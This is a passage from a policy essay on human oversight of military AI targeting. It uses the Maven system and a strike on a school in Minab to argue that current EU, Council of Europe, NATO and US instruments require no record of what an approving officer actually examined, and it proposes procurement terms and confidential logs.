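- An officer may have checked the recommendation against Maven's own summary, which drew on the same old records, and taken the agreement as confirmation.

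A log with only the approver's name and the time would be the same in all three cases. A record of which files and images the officer opened, with the date of each image, would help to distinguish the cases. If a recent satellite photograph of the school was available and nobody opened it, the review was at fault. If the officer studied the newest image in the system and it was ten years old, the main fault lay in the intelligence, and a second reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the target too.

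US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. This is much weaker evidence about review time than Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, because several teams can review targets at once and planners can approve them weeks before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether the targets are legitimate. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Neither Feldstein nor Bloomberg said how long anyone spent on the school, but the military's own records might show this.

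The AI Act would not have applied to any of this. US forces were using Maven outside the EU, against targets in Iran, and for a military purpose, which Article 2(3) excludes. The Act's high-risk rules had also not yet begun to apply.

### What military rules ask for instead

Several international and national instruments deal with human control of military AI, but none of those in the table requires a record that a person examined a particular target.

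| Instrument | Status | What it asks for | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Requires documentation, but not for defence |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Alliance policy | Among other things, "explainability and traceability" | States a principle |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US defence department | Room for human judgement over the use of force, and senior review of certain autonomous weapons | Requires approvals of weapons, not a log of each target |
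| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Not legally binding | Responsible development and use, including training for users | Calls for auditable design documentation |
| European Defence Fund rules | Binding conditions for EU money | No funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control | No log of each human decision |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention comes closest to a real duty to keep records. It requires states to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and available to the bodies entitled to see it. But it excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify because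 the European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exclusion. States remain bound by that older convention, so a victim could still bring a claim, but the claim would not by itself supply a missing log. The European Parliament approved the AI convention in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

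One of the principles NATO adopted in 2021 is traceability, meaning that people should be able to understand and review AI applications, including through their sources and procedures. Article 12 of the AI Act also uses the term, and in both texts it refers mainly to the system. An army could trace exactly how its software arrived at a recommendation without knowing whether the officer who accepted it had read anything.

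The US directive is much more concrete. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, which produces a record of who approved the weapon. However, the directive mainly covers weapons that can select and attack targets, so software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people, probably falls outside the senior review. Having a human make the decision thus removes a safeguard, much as having a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

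The 2023 declaration, which the United States launched and dozens of countries have endorsed, expressly mentions automation bias. It calls on countries to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and the risk of relying on it too much, and to ensure that defence staff can audit how developers built a system. A military auditor could use development documents to discover that Maven drew on old records, but not to find out what an officer did with the result.

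The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development. It requires that human control of autonomous weapons be possible, so a weapon with a working "abort" button could qualify even if its operators never had time to press it. AI CERTs, which sells AI certificates, reports that the fund's contracts rarely require risk assessments like those in the AI Act, and that no EU body tracks whether the results of the research later appear in police or border software. AI CERTs is a weak source, but if its second claim is correct, authorities would struggle to spot the borrowed system in the earlier example.

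Purchase contracts may be the most direct way to get better records. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains that the NATO principles and the US directive reach suppliers through procurement terms. An army could require its supplier to log every file an officer opens before approving a target, without waiting for a treaty. But armies may not want this. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

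### Proposals to fill the gap

Since 2025, several authors have called for more regulation of military AI. In *Blind Spots in AI Governance*, Kulueva (2025) recommends changes to address its exclusion from the Act and is particularly concerned about high-stakes decisions. Finabel, an organisation of land forces that might have been expected to defend the exclusion, goes further and says the EU has a duty to regulate military AI in line with humanitarian law and to promote such rules internationally. The European Defence Agency published a long paper on trustworthy military AI in May 2025, but it is not binding. Legislators did not change Article 2(3) when they amended the AI Act in July 2026.

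The American commentary on Foreign Policy In Focus criticises the lack of any requirement to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened when an AI-supported operation causes grave civilian harm. Lewis similarly puts less weight on whether a human or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the result afterwards. An audit after a strike would depend on records made before it. If nobody had logged what the approving officer opened, the auditors would have to rely on the officer's memory.

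Armies have good reasons to resist publishing such records, which could reveal sources, methods and the names of people whom an enemy might attack. Those reasons apply less to keeping the records and showing them to inspectors with security clearance. Under EU law on airline passenger screening, a judge can already examine the evidence for a match even when state security prevents the passenger from seeing it. A similar military rule could require the officer to record the date of the newest image examined and the reason for accepting the target, and allow only a military inspector or a court to see the entry. In Minab, a two-line entry of this kind might have shown whether the officer knew how old the information was.
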